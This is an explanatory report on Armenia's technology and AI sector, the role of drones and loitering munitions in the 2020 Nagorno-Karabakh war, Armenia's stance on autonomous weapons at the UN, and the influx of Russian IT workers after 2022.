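# Armenia and AI: its technology sector, the Firebird–NVIDIA AI factory and the drone war of 2020

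## Which companies, laboratories and schools make up Armenia's AI sector?

Armenia is a landlocked country of about three million people in the South Caucasus. Its AI sector consists of software companies that sell mostly abroad, the engineering offices of American chip and software firms, a small research laboratory called YerevaNN and several university groups. Since August 2026 the country has also had a large data centre filled with American chips. Armenia was already a centre for electronics and computer research in the Soviet period, and its scientists helped develop the Soviet Union's computing systems, according to *From Bet to Boom*, a June 2026 article in the magazine of AGBU, a diaspora charity.

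After 1991 Armenia depended on Russia for gas, much of its trade and its defence, and Russia kept an army base in Gyumri. In 2015 Armenia joined the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), a customs union with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Turkey and Azerbaijan had both closed their borders with Armenia by 1993, which made heavy goods expensive to export but did not affect software exports.

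The alliance with Russia did not preserve Armenian control of Nagorno-Karabakh, an internationally recognised part of Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan retook much of it in a six-week war in 2020, making heavy use of armed drones. It took the rest in September 2023, when Russian peacekeepers did not intervene and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled to Armenia. The Armenian government then turned towards the West. It froze its participation in the Russian-led military alliance in 2024, and in 2025 parliament backed a bid for EU membership. That August, Armenia and the United States signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors, but Armenia has stayed in the EAEU.

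AI is now central to how Armenia presents itself. Euronews' *Armenia's AI Silk Road aims to reconnect East and West* (2026) describes an attempt to turn technical talent into economic influence, and MassisPost's *DigiTec 2026 Brings Together Technology Leaders to Advance Armenia’s AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that the theme of the industry's annual conference was Armenia's aim of becoming a global AI hub. The sector's current size is harder to establish. AGBU puts the technology industry at 7% of GDP, while Emerging Europe's *IT sector in focus* gives 5.5% for value added. The latter also counts 99 start-ups, 54 of them in software and data, but neither source separates AI from other software.

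### Picsart, Krisp and SuperAnnotate

Picsart started as a photo editor for phones and now generates and edits images and video. Tools like this use two kinds of model. A segmentation model assigns each pixel to the subject or the background, so a user can cut out a person or product without tracing the outline. A generative model produces new pixels from a written prompt or an existing picture, and can extend a photograph past its frame or animate a still image. According to Picsart's company page, reviewed in September 2026, users can choose among "leading models" and save a sequence of steps to run again on new material. This suggests that the company contributes as much through the editing tools around the models as through the models themselves.

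In March 2026 Picsart added AI agents, which carry out a whole job from an instruction. According to Picsart's announcement, users can brief the agents and approve their work over WhatsApp or Telegram. Dataconomy lists resizing, remixing photos and editing product images among their tasks.

Hovhannes Avoyan founded Picsart in Armenia in 2011. The company funded itself for two years and then raised $10 million from the American venture firm Sequoia in late 2014 (Rao, 2015, *Picsart, a mobile photo-editing app, to raise $15 million*). Its valuation passed $1 billion in 2021. Global Miami Magazine's *Hovhannes Avoyan’s AI-powered content creation platform* puts the total raised at $195 million and the staff at more than 1,000. The headquarters are in Miami and were previously in San Francisco. Picsart lists teams in seven cities, including Yerevan, and the magazine reports that the company once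 ran most of its operations in Armenia.

In its recent results, Picsart reports 1.1 billion AI images and videos since launch and 4.6 million pieces of AI content a day. At that daily rate, reaching the total would take about eight months, so most of the activity is probably recent. Picsart claims more than 100 million "creators and businesses", while AGBU puts its active users at 150 million.

Krisp's first product removes background noise from calls. Noise-removal software usually cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and turns each slice into a spectrum. A neural network then estimates how much of the energy at each frequency comes from the voice, and the software turns down the rest before it rebuilds the sound. Changing an accent is harder because the program has to alter the speech itself. It must render the speaker's phonemes (the sound units that tell one word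 from another) in a different accent but the same voice, without waiting for the sentence to end.

Krisp's earlier accent tool changed the speaker's side of the call and ran on the user's own device (Dallke, *See how Krisp's new AI tool gives people American-sounding accents*). In March 2026 the company launched a system that runs on the listener's device instead. It clarifies the phonemes that people commonly mishear across accents, while everyone else on the call hears the speaker unchanged (SiliconANGLE, *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion*, 2026). A version for call centres uses a single model that adapts to any incoming accent, so nobody has to select one, and Krisp states that only the agent hears the altered audio. These descriptions come from the company, and a listening test that counted the words people catch with and without the conversion would be better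 evidence.

Davit Baghdasaryan, the chief executive, left the American communications company Twilio before founding Krisp in 2017 with Arto Minasyan, whom Krisp's release names as president. Krisp Technologies Inc. is based in Berkeley, California. According to Dallke, it has raised a little over $17 million, less than a tenth of Picsart's total. Twilio's speaker biography, *Davit Baghdasaryan*, credits Krisp with reaching more than 200 million devices, but that figure doesn't show how many people use the software or pay for it. The evidence about Krisp's work in Yerevan is thin. Video Highlight's *The Rise of Voice Productivity with Krisp CEO Davit Baghdasaryan*, a machine-made summary of a podcast, places much of the engineering team there and says Baghdasaryan divides his time between Armenia and San Francisco.

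SuperAnnotate sells to people who build AI models. A vision model learns to recognise cars from thousands of pictures in which someone has marked each car with a box or, for finer work, pixel by pixel. Vahan Petrosyan was writing a PhD on image segmentation at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, when he saw that an algorithm could do much of this tedious marking. According to KTH (2025), he built the tool with his brother Tigran and Oscar Örnberg, a KTH student. KTH's holding company made the first investment, and Vahan moved to Silicon Valley after the team joined a start-up programme in Berkeley.

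The product has since expanded beyond images. Customers use it to assemble and correct training data for language models, compare how models perform when trained on different data, and hire freelance annotators through a marketplace, according to SiliconANGLE's *SuperAnnotate snags $13M in funding to take on Scale AI* (2025). In the latest recorded investment, in July 2025, Dell Technologies Capital put in about $13 million, bringing the financing round to $50 million. SuperAnnotate's announcement of the first part of that round names NVIDIA and the data company Databricks among the investors, and KTH describes Databricks as one of SuperAnnotate's largest customers too. Writing from San Francisco, SuperAnnotate (2025) reported that its software revenue grew fivefold during 2024, which is hard to interpret without the starting figure. The Yerevan news site 168.am describes the company's Armenian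 connection only as "R&D roots in Armenia".

### What "Armenian-rooted" means

According to AGBU, a defining feature of the sector is that diaspora founders build companies in Silicon Valley or Europe and keep their engineers in Yerevan. Several other companies fit this pattern. ServiceTitan makes software that plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople use to run their businesses. Its founders grew up in the United States, it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in 2024, and it employs more than 400 people in Yerevan. Podcastle sells AI tools for recording and editing podcasts. Cognaize uses AI to process financial documents. SoloLearn, now based in San Francisco, teaches programming to about 30 million users.

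"Armenian-rooted" therefore describes a company's founders and engineers. The parent company, the investors and most of the customers are typically American. Armenia's market of three million people could not support a company of Picsart's size, and start-ups usually find it easier to raise American venture capital as American corporations. Armenia gets the salaries, the taxes on them and the experience, but much of the profit from a sale or stock-market listing goes to shareholders abroad.

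The loose use of the label "Armenian" makes the statistics hard to interpret. AGBU describes Cognaize as Armenia's highest-funded "pure high-tech" start-up, with $20 million, yet SuperAnnotate's last round alone was two and a half times as large. Emerging Europe reports $2.16 billion of investment in Armenian start-ups between 2017 and 2025, but ServiceTitan alone has raised $1.4 billion, so the total depends heavily on whether companies like it are counted. KTH presents SuperAnnotate as a Swedish success, and it could just as well be counted as one.

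Some of the money and attention returns to Armenia. Baghdasaryan founded BigStory VC, an early-stage fund in Yerevan, according to EVN Report's *Davit Baghdasaryan* (2023). Avoyan is a trustee of the American University of Armenia and received a state order for his services to education, science and the economy, according to the President of Armenia's office in *President Vahagn Khachaturyan received Picsart Founder and CEO Hovhannes Avoyan* (2026). Among the multinationals, Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, employs over 1,000 people in Armenia, and NVIDIA and AMD run engineering centres there.

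### YerevaNN and the universities

YerevaNN publishes its research openly, so its work is easier to judge than a company's. Its founding director, Hrant Khachatrian, also leads the machine-learning group at Yerevan State University, and many YerevaNN researchers belong to that group too.

One line of its work concerns drug discovery. Chemists write a molecule as a string of characters, so a language model can learn to write molecules much as it learns to write sentences. Guevorguian, Bedrosian and colleagues (2024), in *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models*, a paper that they have since revised, took existing models of 125 million to 2 billion parameters and trained them further on 110 million molecules with their properties. They then put the models inside an evolutionary search, Mol-E, which runs as follows:

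1. The program keeps a pool of the best molecules found so far.
2. It draws a few at random and prompts the model for new molecules with a given degree of similarity to them.
3. A scoring function, the "oracle", rates each new molecule, and only the highest scorers stay in the pool.
4. If the best score has not improved for a set number of rounds, the program trains the model on the pool and its scores, then asks it for molecules with a high score.

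The standard benchmark has 23 design tasks, with a limit of 10,000 oracle calls for each. A method can earn up to one point per task, and it scores higher if it finds good molecules early. The best version of Mol-E scored 17.5, against 16.7 for the next comparable method, and reached 20.6 when the prompt described each goal. One rival scored 19.0, but the comparison excludes it because its developers had trained it against each oracle beforehand without counting those calls. The oracles are computer programs, so the gain is in search efficiency. Mol-E also outperformed the methods the team compared it with in a separate test on three proteins, where the score included a simulation of how a molecule fits the protein. Laboratory tests would be needed to show whether the molecules work as drugs.

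The other paper, *GeoCrossBench* (Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2025), measures how well models trained on images from one satellite work on images from another. Satellites record different bands of light, and some use radar. Most labelled images come from older satellites, so it would be useful if a model trained on those could also handle data from a new one. The paper tests 13 models on ten datasets, for tasks such as mapping floods and classifying land. Each model was trained on one set of bands, then tested on the same bands, on entirely different ones, and on the original bands with new ones added.

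The most important finding is that every model did worse when the bands differed from those used in training. With the same bands, the best model averaged 61 points out of 100. With entirely different bands, the best average was 23. Every model also did worse when it received extra bands in addition to those it was trained on. On one dataset with 17 classes of terrain, models trained on optical images and tested on radar generally scored close to the 6% expected from guessing, while training directly on radar brought the better ones to 35%. The team's own model came a close second on unseen bands. The paper discloses that a later audit found this model's initial training had included nearly all the test images of one dataset, without their labels. The top three overall scores are within 0.3 points of each other, and the team declares no winner.

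Other university work is similarly applied. A second group at Yerevan State University develops models that let drones follow written instructions, according to Tovmasyan's *A Cold Room, a Hot Field* (2026). The university's publication lists include work by Khachatrian on locating a device from radio signals when buildings block the direct path. The American University of Armenia's *AUA Researchers Co-Author IEEE Access Study on Explainable AI for Cloud Computing* (2026) describes a method for tracing faults in cloud systems to their cause, developed by researchers from that university, Yerevan State University and the National Academy of Sciences. A local science foundation funded the work. The community is small, and ML Reading Group Yerevan uses its mailing list to announce Friday sessions where YerevaNN and university researchers present recent papers.

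The newest Armenian-language model came from a team called COPA, whose first author also works at NVIDIA. Most models need many tokens, the units that a model reads, to represent Armenian text. Llama 3.1 splits an average Armenian word into about 12 tokens, and Google's Gemma 4 splits it into about four. The team therefore started from a small version of Gemma 4 and trained it on 15 years of Armenian news (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026, *From Zero to Hero*). At first, this training made the model's writing more fluent but reduced its knowledge, and in one run its score on a reading test fell by 21 points. An earlier Armenian model, HyGPT, scored 17 points lower on the same test than the model it was built from.

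The team addressed this by adding a small amount of mathematics and science to the training data. An AI model translated 373,000 English problems, with numbers and formulas masked so that translation could not corrupt them. A second model then solved each problem in Armenian, and most problems were kept only if its answer matched the original. Two native speakers checked 300 of the problems and accepted 299. When these problems replaced 6% of the training mix and the learning rate was lowered, the reading score rose to almost 10 points above the original Gemma's. The average across six tests rose from 0.48 to 0.50, ahead of every other open Armenian model. This is a modest gain from a single training run, but the models scored nearly the same on three of the tests, and the average on the other three rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The data may be the more lasting contribution, and COPA released it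 with the model and the full training recipe.

None of this research is about AI safety. Arakelyan and colleagues did not tune their model for safety or assess how safe it is, and they advise against offering it to the public without further alignment work.

### How TUMO teaches

Technical education in Armenia starts early and largely outside school. The TUMO Center for Creative Technologies is a free after-school programme where teenagers direct their own learning in subjects such as programming, robotics, animation and digital design. PwC's *Armenia IT industry overview* (2021) describes a curriculum of 14 subjects taught through self-learning activities, workshops and project labs. Thousands of teenagers attend each year, and cities abroad have opened centres on the same model. In January 2026 MassisPost reported that TUMO had secured full funding for a full-scale centre in Vanadzor, in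 the north, due by 2028. A second network, Armath, runs engineering clubs for children from the age of 10.

TUMO widens the pool of teenagers who might choose a technical degree, but it does not train them in AI research. Emerging Europe found that the number of students in computing-related fields grew by almost 22% between 2022 and 2024, while the number of graduates rose by less than 10%, so much of the increase has yet to reach employers.

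### What holds the sector back

Computing power was the most obvious limit until recently. Companies such as Picsart could rent GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models, from cloud providers. Khachatrian told Tovmasyan that nobody in Armenia outside a few such companies had comparable access. Yerevan State University owned 16 GPUs before it opened a centre with 64 NVIDIA H100 chips in January 2026. The satellite experiments alone took 11,900 hours of H100 time, equivalent to running 16 H100s continuously for a month.

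Capital is scarce for Armenian start-ups. In 2021 the director of a local investors' network told PwC that his new venture fund was the only one registered in Armenia, although funds registered elsewhere also invested there. According to Emerging Europe, start-ups raised about 17% more in 2024 than in 2023, but the number of deals fell by 52%, so the average deal more than doubled in size. The same article ranks Armenia 14th of 32 countries for talent and 29th for business environment.

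The shortage of senior staff is the hardest to fix. A regional director at the American firm DISQO told PwC in 2021 that Armenia had plenty of junior engineers and some mid-level ones, and that companies were training their own seniors. Engineers who arrived from Russia after 2022 have eased the shortage for employers, but research has a separate problem with pay. The state gave YerevaNN essentially nothing when it began, but now provides more than half of its funding. Khachatrian says a research career needs good computers and good salaries, and that the salaries are still harder to provide. He says his team has already drawn on most of the grants available in Armenia.

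## What did drones do in the 2020 war, and what rules does Armenia want for autonomous weapons?

The evidence suggests that drones were essential to Azerbaijan's victory in the 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but that Azerbaijan also needed a ground campaign with heavy casualties. Its defence ministry showed videos of drone strikes on its website and on big screens in the capital, Baku, and many commentators concluded that drones had won the war. Some also saw a step towards autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. It is not known whether any of the drones chose a target without an operator.

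### Azerbaijan's drones and their operators

Azerbaijan's main new weapon in 2020 was the Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted Turkish drone. It can watch an area for hours and fire missiles at targets up to 8 km away. TB2s filmed most of the strike videos that Azerbaijan released, but some of those videos show a different drone hitting the target. The TB2 may often have been the spotter, so the videos don't show how many of the strikes it carried out.

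Azerbaijan also had three types of Israeli loitering munition, drones that circle over an area, then dive into a target and explode. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) compiles the public information on all three.

| | Harop | SkyStriker | Orbiter 1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 135 kg | 35 kg | 13 kg |
| Maximum range | 200 km | 100 km | 100 km |
| Maximum flight time | 9 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
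| Estimated stock | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Operator's role, as publicly described | Picks the target on a video image and can abort | Designates the target and can abort until two seconds before impact | Flies the drone or watches its video feed throughout |

These weapons automate most of the steps before and after the decision to attack. A Harop flies itself to the search area and sends back video. The operator selects a target on the screen and the drone dives at it, but the operator can still call off the attack. The SkyStriker's manufacturer, Elbit Systems, calls it "fully autonomous" but also says it strikes targets an operator has designated. The industry calls this arrangement "human in the loop".

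The Harop can also home in on air-defence radar signals. An older Israeli drone, the Harpy, does this without any human assessment of the target, and some analysts describe the Harop in similar terms. Azerbaijan reportedly used this ability in an ambush, sending old Antonov An-2 biplanes, converted to fly by remote control, towards Armenian positions as bait. When the air-defence crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, Harops dived at the radars. If the reports are accurate, the operators may have had little to decide, because the radar signal had already identified the target. Bode and Watts conclude that the Harop may be technically able to attack without human assessment but that its users currently keep an operator in the loop. They draw a similar conclusion about the SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K.

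Nobody outside the Azerbaijani military knows how it set these weapons in 2020. Photographs of a burnt-out vehicle rarely show which munition hit it or whether a person approved the target. Most descriptions of the operator's role come from manufacturers, who have reasons to adjust them. Bode and Watts cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that its maker, STM, originally advertised as autonomous. In 2021 a UN panel linked the Kargu-2 to attacks in Libya that might have needed no human approval. STM then stopped calling it autonomous in its marketing and stressed the operator's control. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only its description of the drone.

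An operator's approval can also involve very little. An Elbit official described selecting a SkyStriker target as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". Bode and Watts worry that such control becomes nominal, because the operator depends on what the sensors and software show and may have only seconds to judge it.

The question matters most when the target is a person. The Orbiter 1K's maker markets it for attacks on people and unarmoured vehicles. In April 2016, during an earlier round of fighting, Armenia's defence ministry reported that a Harop had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. This may have been the first use of a loitering munition in combat, but the operator's role is unclear. In 2020 the fighting reached populated areas, but Bode and Watts are unsure whether Azerbaijan used loitering munitions there.

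### Counting the losses

Neither side released reliable figures. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) is the most careful attempt to work with the available numbers. It compares two lists. One is the Azerbaijani president's summary of the Armenian equipment his forces had destroyed, published three weeks after the ceasefire. The other is from Oryx, an independent group that collects photographs and videos of wrecked equipment and, where possible, identifies what destroyed it.

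The pictures cover nearly 60% of the losses that Azerbaijan claimed, and drones caused 75% of the losses in the pictures. The pictures therefore attribute about 45% of the claimed losses to drones (0.60 × 0.75). The true share could be higher. If drones also caused 75% of the losses that nobody photographed, they caused 75% of all the claimed losses. If Azerbaijan exaggerated its total, the documented drone strikes would account for a larger share of the actual losses.

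The 563 documented drone kills average about 13 a day over the 44 days of the war. Applying the 75% share to everything Azerbaijan claimed raises the rate to about 22 a day. Hecht does not consider either rate overwhelming, although the strikes were probably spread unevenly, with at least four days without any, according to the Armenians. A daily average is also hard to interpret without knowing how much equipment Armenia had.

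Artillery accounts for 38% of the documented drone kills, trucks for 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles for 22%. Most of the strikes therefore fell behind the front line, on the guns, reserves and supplies that front-line troops depended on. Azerbaijan's official statements suggest that its drones concentrated on air defences in the first days. Bode and Watts likewise describe loitering munitions attacking radars and missile launchers first, then artillery, assembling troops, armour and supply lines.

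The pictures probably overstate the drones' share because drones film their own attacks, unlike artillery. Azerbaijan released videos only of successful strikes, so they can't be used to calculate how often drones missed. The pictures may also understate how many trucks drones destroyed. Hecht argues that drones hit almost all the destroyed trucks, including those without a documented cause, because the trucks were too far from the front for artillery to be a likely explanation. The count is also uncertain because Azerbaijan's piloted aircraft and helicopters flew about 600 missions, and there is only anecdotal information about what they hit.

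Official claims about losses are less reliable than pictures. By 7 October Azerbaijan had claimed 61 air-defence targets. Two days later it cut that total to 27 and its count of tanks and other armoured vehicles from 275 to 232. Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones, 25 combat aircraft and 16 helicopters but provided no evidence. Nine days after the war ended, an Armenian general resigned and called all the defence ministry's statements lies.

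### Did drones win the war?

Uzi Rubin argued in a December 2020 paper for Israel's Begin-Sadat Center for Strategic Studies that this was the first war in which unmanned aircraft had overwhelmed a conventional ground force. In his account, Azerbaijan's drones first destroyed a "formidable" Armenian air defence, then destroyed tanks, artillery and supply trucks until the army could no longer resist. Azerbaijan's ground forces then took the decisive position.

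Hecht answers that an army advancing against an opponent already broken by drones would not be expected to lose as many soldiers as Azerbaijan did. Azerbaijan admitted at least 2,900 dead and had several thousand wounded. Armenia had almost 4,000 dead and missing, less than one and a half times Azerbaijan's admitted deaths. Azerbaijan's ground attacks also failed repeatedly in the first days, and it suffered further defeats after breaking through. In Hecht's view, Azerbaijan won by continuing to attack despite heavy losses and gradually wearing the Armenians down, with drones tipping the balance.

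Armenia's air defence was large but mostly unsuitable for stopping drones. The TB2 could fire from beyond the range of the Strela-10 and Osa systems. The Kub, Krug and S-300 systems had longer ranges, but their radars were designed to detect larger and faster aircraft. They filtered out small, slow objects, including the drones, to avoid false alarms from things like birds. Only the Tor, a newer Russian system, was a real threat to both the TB2s and the loitering munitions, and Armenia apparently had six of them for the whole mountainous region.

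The crews also operated the Tors separately, so no system protected another. Near the end of the war, Azerbaijani forces watched one from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove it into a garage. They then destroyed it by attacking the building with several loitering munitions.

Azerbaijan had used loitering munitions in skirmishes since 2016, so Armenia had some warning. But after four days of fighting in July 2020, an Armenian general announced that the army had shot down more than a dozen Israeli strike drones. Hecht offers two explanations for why Armenia's defences did so much worse two months later. They may have been adequate against loitering munitions, which have to fly close to their targets, but not against the missiles of the newly acquired TB2. Or Azerbaijan may have used few drones in the earlier clashes, and Armenia became overconfident after shooting some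 of them down.

Electronic jamming gave Armenian forces limited protection from drones. They reportedly used a Russian system successfully for several days, though it is unclear whether it brought drones down or only forced pilots to control them manually. Better camouflage would probably not have changed the outcome. The terrain offers little cover, and the drones' cameras found vehicles under nets and in small woods. Units that stay hidden also cannot bring up reinforcements or counter-attack.

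Rubin and Hecht disagree less than they seem to. Hecht accepts that Azerbaijan could not have achieved the same success without drones, and that nobody can calculate exactly how much they contributed to the victory. The casualty figures are inconsistent with an easy advance behind a drone campaign. The drones were so effective because the air defence was weak, but that does not make them less important to the result. It mainly limits what other countries can infer from the war, because a better-equipped opponent might have shot down many more drones.

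Hecht also argues that a strong conventional air force would have done at least as well as drones did. Azerbaijan could not afford one, and drones gave it many of the same capabilities at a much lower price. So for a country in Armenia's position, a neighbour with a modest air force can become a serious threat from the air within a few years. Hecht recommends that each battalion travel with a group of mobile weapons that shoots down both drones and the munitions they release. Jamming can help, but it can also bring down friendly drones, and any active defence reveals its position through the signals it sends.

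Armenia had its own loitering munitions in 2020. According to Bode and Watts, it used a domestic model, the HRSH, to little apparent effect. Hecht writes that only Azerbaijan used armed drones, so any Armenian use was probably small.

### What Armenia asks for at the UN

Armenia's diplomats set out its position on autonomous weapons in two speeches in 2025. Neither mentioned Azerbaijan or the 2020 war.

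In the first speech, *Statement by the delegation of Armenia*, Kotanjyan (2025) told the UN Disarmament Commission in April that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those that use AI. That law requires armed forces to tell soldiers from civilians (distinction), to avoid civilian harm excessive for the military gain (proportionality) and to take care in planning and carrying out attacks (precaution). Armenia wants a ban on any autonomous weapon that cannot meet these requirements. It also considers systems impermissible if they operate without human control and judgement suited to the context, and it insists that people remain responsible for decisions.

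The second speech, in October, endorsed the "two-tier approach" that many governments favour. Kotanjyan (2025), in *Statement by Mr. Arsen Kotanjyan, First Secretary of the Delegation of Armenia*, described the tiers as follows:

- States would ban autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate and that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law.
- They would develop additional measures for other autonomous weapons, to bring any use of them into line with the law.

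The two speeches differ slightly on human control. In the April speech, any weapon without human control was impermissible. Under the October wording, such a weapon might fall into the second tier if its user could show that it complied with the law. Armenia has not publicly explained how it would treat such a case.

Neither tier would clearly cover the drones that Azerbaijan used in 2020. The October speech defined autonomous weapons as those that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's direct intervention. A pilot controls the TB2, and the loitering munitions had an operator in the loop if the manufacturers' descriptions are accurate. Bode and Watts recommend rules that would apply to such drones more directly. They want states to preserve real-time human assessment of each target, limit the time and area over which these weapons can search, and ban sensor-based weapons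 that target people.

Armenia's most distinctive demand is that governments exercise the "utmost due diligence" before they authorise transfers of autonomous weapons. Kotanjyan made this request and regretted that the UN's expert talks had not fully addressed transfers. The issue is relevant to Armenia because Azerbaijan bought its drones from Turkey and Israel. But a rule on transfers would apply only to weapons that count as autonomous, and it would not affect production inside Azerbaijan, which has already manufactured SkyStrikers itself.

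### The votes and the Geneva talks

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. They do not bind governments, but the votes show where each country stands. The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Vote | Result | Armenia | Azerbaijan | Israel | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/62, Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | In favour | Did not vote | Abstained | Abstained |
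| Draft of resolution 80/57, committee, November 2025 | 156–5–8 | In favour | Did not vote | Against | Abstained |
| Resolution 80/57, Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Neither against nor abstaining | Neither against nor abstaining | Against | Abstained |

The 2024 votes come from the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Armenia co-sponsored the 2025 resolution and voted for it in committee, according to the United Nations record. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the countries that opposed the resolution or abstained in the final vote that December. Armenia presumably voted for the resolution, since it had co-sponsored it, and Azerbaijan either voted for it or did not vote.

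Azerbaijan's absence from the committee vote was probably deliberate. It took part in other disarmament votes in the same session, including several on weapons in space, but is not on any of the voting lists for this resolution.

Armenia backed ten of the 11 paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. It did not vote on the other, which noted the UN Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding treaty and passed by 135 votes to 3. Armenia may have missed the vote by accident or held back out of caution. Both of its 2025 speeches called for a ban on some weapons, but neither explicitly called for a treaty.

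According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the General Assembly resolution urged countries to complete the elements of an international instrument "with a view to future negotiation". It did not ask them to begin negotiating immediately. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for that year's resolution, the campaign group reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

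The detailed work takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons. A group of government experts finished three years of talks there on 5 September 2026. Their final report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. These points closely match Armenia's position. But Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version omits the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and references to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international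 law.

That last change is a smaller loss for Armenia than for some other states, because Armenia's argument rests mainly on humanitarian law. The loss of traceability and explainability could matter more. To establish who was responsible for a strike like the one on the bus in 2016, investigators would need records of what the weapon detected and what the operator approved.

By the end of the expert talks, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) put the number at nearly 100 by November. At the convention's review conference, however, the 128 participating states agreed on 21 November only to start drafting an instrument over the next two years. Opposition from the United States and Russia left open whether it will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots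 agree to more talks* (2026). Armenia therefore has until 2028 to press for rules on transfers, but Israel and Turkey, which supplied Azerbaijan's drones, have not supported even the General Assembly's non-binding resolutions.

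## How did the sanctions on Russia change Armenia's tech workforce and electronics trade?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought thousands of Russian programmers to Armenia, and employment in the country's IT sector grew by half within a year. The Western sanctions that followed made Armenia a supplier of foreign electronics to Russia. Mobile phones are the largest part of that trade. Chips were a much smaller part but drew more attention, because Russia needs Western chips for its weapons.

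### Who came, and why to Armenia

Relocants, the people and companies that moved from Russia or Belarus after the invasion, arrived in two waves. The first came in March and April 2022 and the second that autumn, after Russia began drafting reservists, according to *How Russian Migration Fuels Armenia’s IT Sector Growth*, an article from the Armenian think tank APRI. The article estimates that up to 100,000 Russians arrived and that up to 60,000 of them were still in Armenia in October 2023. *Assessment among citizens of Russian Federation, Ukraine and Belarus living in Armenia* (2023), from the UN's migration agency, IOM, similarly estimates that 53,000 to 58,000 citizens of the three countries were living there temporarily, more than 90% of them Russian. About 77% of the 645 people in IOM's survey worked in IT, but the sample was not fully representative.

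Tax records give a more reliable count, though it leaves out sole proprietors and people who worked remotely for employers abroad. According to *Information Technology sector in Armenia 2023*, a study by the advisory company Modex, IT businesses in Armenia employed 286 Russian citizens in January 2022 and 7,215 that December. The number peaked at 8,613 in June 2023.

Armenia was unusually easy for Russians to enter. They needed neither a visa nor an international passport, and could fly direct from several Russian cities. Many Armenians speak Russian, and local banks accepted Russia's Mir payment cards. The EAEU allows free movement of labour, and Tvyal's *SOS Armenian IT*, from an Armenian economics newsletter, argues that this attracted IT companies more than any strength of Armenia's own. APRI gives more credit to the existing IT sector and its business centres. Most of the reasons migrants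 gave IOM concerned access, which fits Tvyal's account better.

Citizens of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had registered 2,696 legal entities in Armenia by the end of April 2022 and 9,228 by the end of March 2023. Many were probably tiny or existed only on paper. Tvyal found that foreign-registered IT companies had an average of 0.74 employees in 2024. The larger arrivals included Miro, which makes an online whiteboard, and the Russian technology company Yandex. The Russian online bank Tinkoff and the games company Saber Interactive were among the fastest-growing employers in 2023, and most of their staff in Armenia were Russian. By the end of that year, six of the 17 largest IT employers had relocated from Russia.

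### Jobs, pay and rents

The number of IT employees in Armenia rose from 20,988 in January 2022 to 33,980 in December 2023. Foreigners' share rose from 4.1% to 27.3%, and Modex attributes about 70% of the growth in employees to foreigners. The sector's turnover increased by 43% in 2023, to 837 billion drams (about $2.1 billion), and its tax payments increased by 51%.

Total pay rose by 36% in 2023, but the average number of employees rose by about a quarter, so pay per employee rose by only about 8%. Emerging Europe reports a "huge spike" in salaries the year before. It puts the average gross salary in information and communications technology (ICT) at €2,028 a month in 2024, up 134% from 2020, compared with a 99% rise across the whole economy. Some of the increase in euros probably reflects the stronger dram.

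The new arrivals did less to ease Armenian companies' shortage of senior engineers than these totals suggest. Modex found that most of the Russians worked for relocated companies, many of which did not usually hire Armenians and had little contact with the local IT community.

Almost 95% of IOM's respondents rented, and their most common complaint was the price and quality of housing. According to Tvyal, renting a flat in Yerevan in 2022–2023 cost more than in Moscow. Armenian tenants faced the same market, usually without an IT salary. APRI put the average net wage in Armenia at around $400 a month, while a programmer with basic skills earned $1,200 to $2,000.

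Workforce counts differ mainly because they cover different groups. Modex's 34,000 are salaried or contract employees of businesses whose main activity is software, data processing or electronics manufacturing. Another 4,834 people were sole proprietors. Emerging Europe's 2024 figure of about 44,000 covers all of ICT, which normally includes telecommunications. Official statistics can also miss relocants. Armenia's statistical committee put IT turnover in 2023 at 450 billion drams, little more than half of Modex's figure, because many companies were missing from the high-tech ministry's register.

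### Departures since 2023

The number of Russian IT employees fell slowly at first, by 351, or 4%, between June and December 2023. In 2024 Tvyal reported two consecutive quarters of shrinking output and an outflow of IT workers, but gave no total for those who left. Some people who moved to Armenia had always treated it as a stopover on the way to Europe or North America. The share of IOM's respondents who were unsure how long they would stay rose from 6% in 2022 to 30% in 2023.

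Tvyal blames the exchange rate first. A dollar bought 480 drams in early 2022 and 386 in 2024, so a company paid in dollars lost about a fifth of its income in local currency. Certified IT companies also lost their profit-tax exemption at the end of 2023 and were due to lose a reduced 10% income-tax rate a year later, while neighbouring Georgia taxed IT companies at 1%. High rents added to the cost of staying, and people who left took their savings with them.

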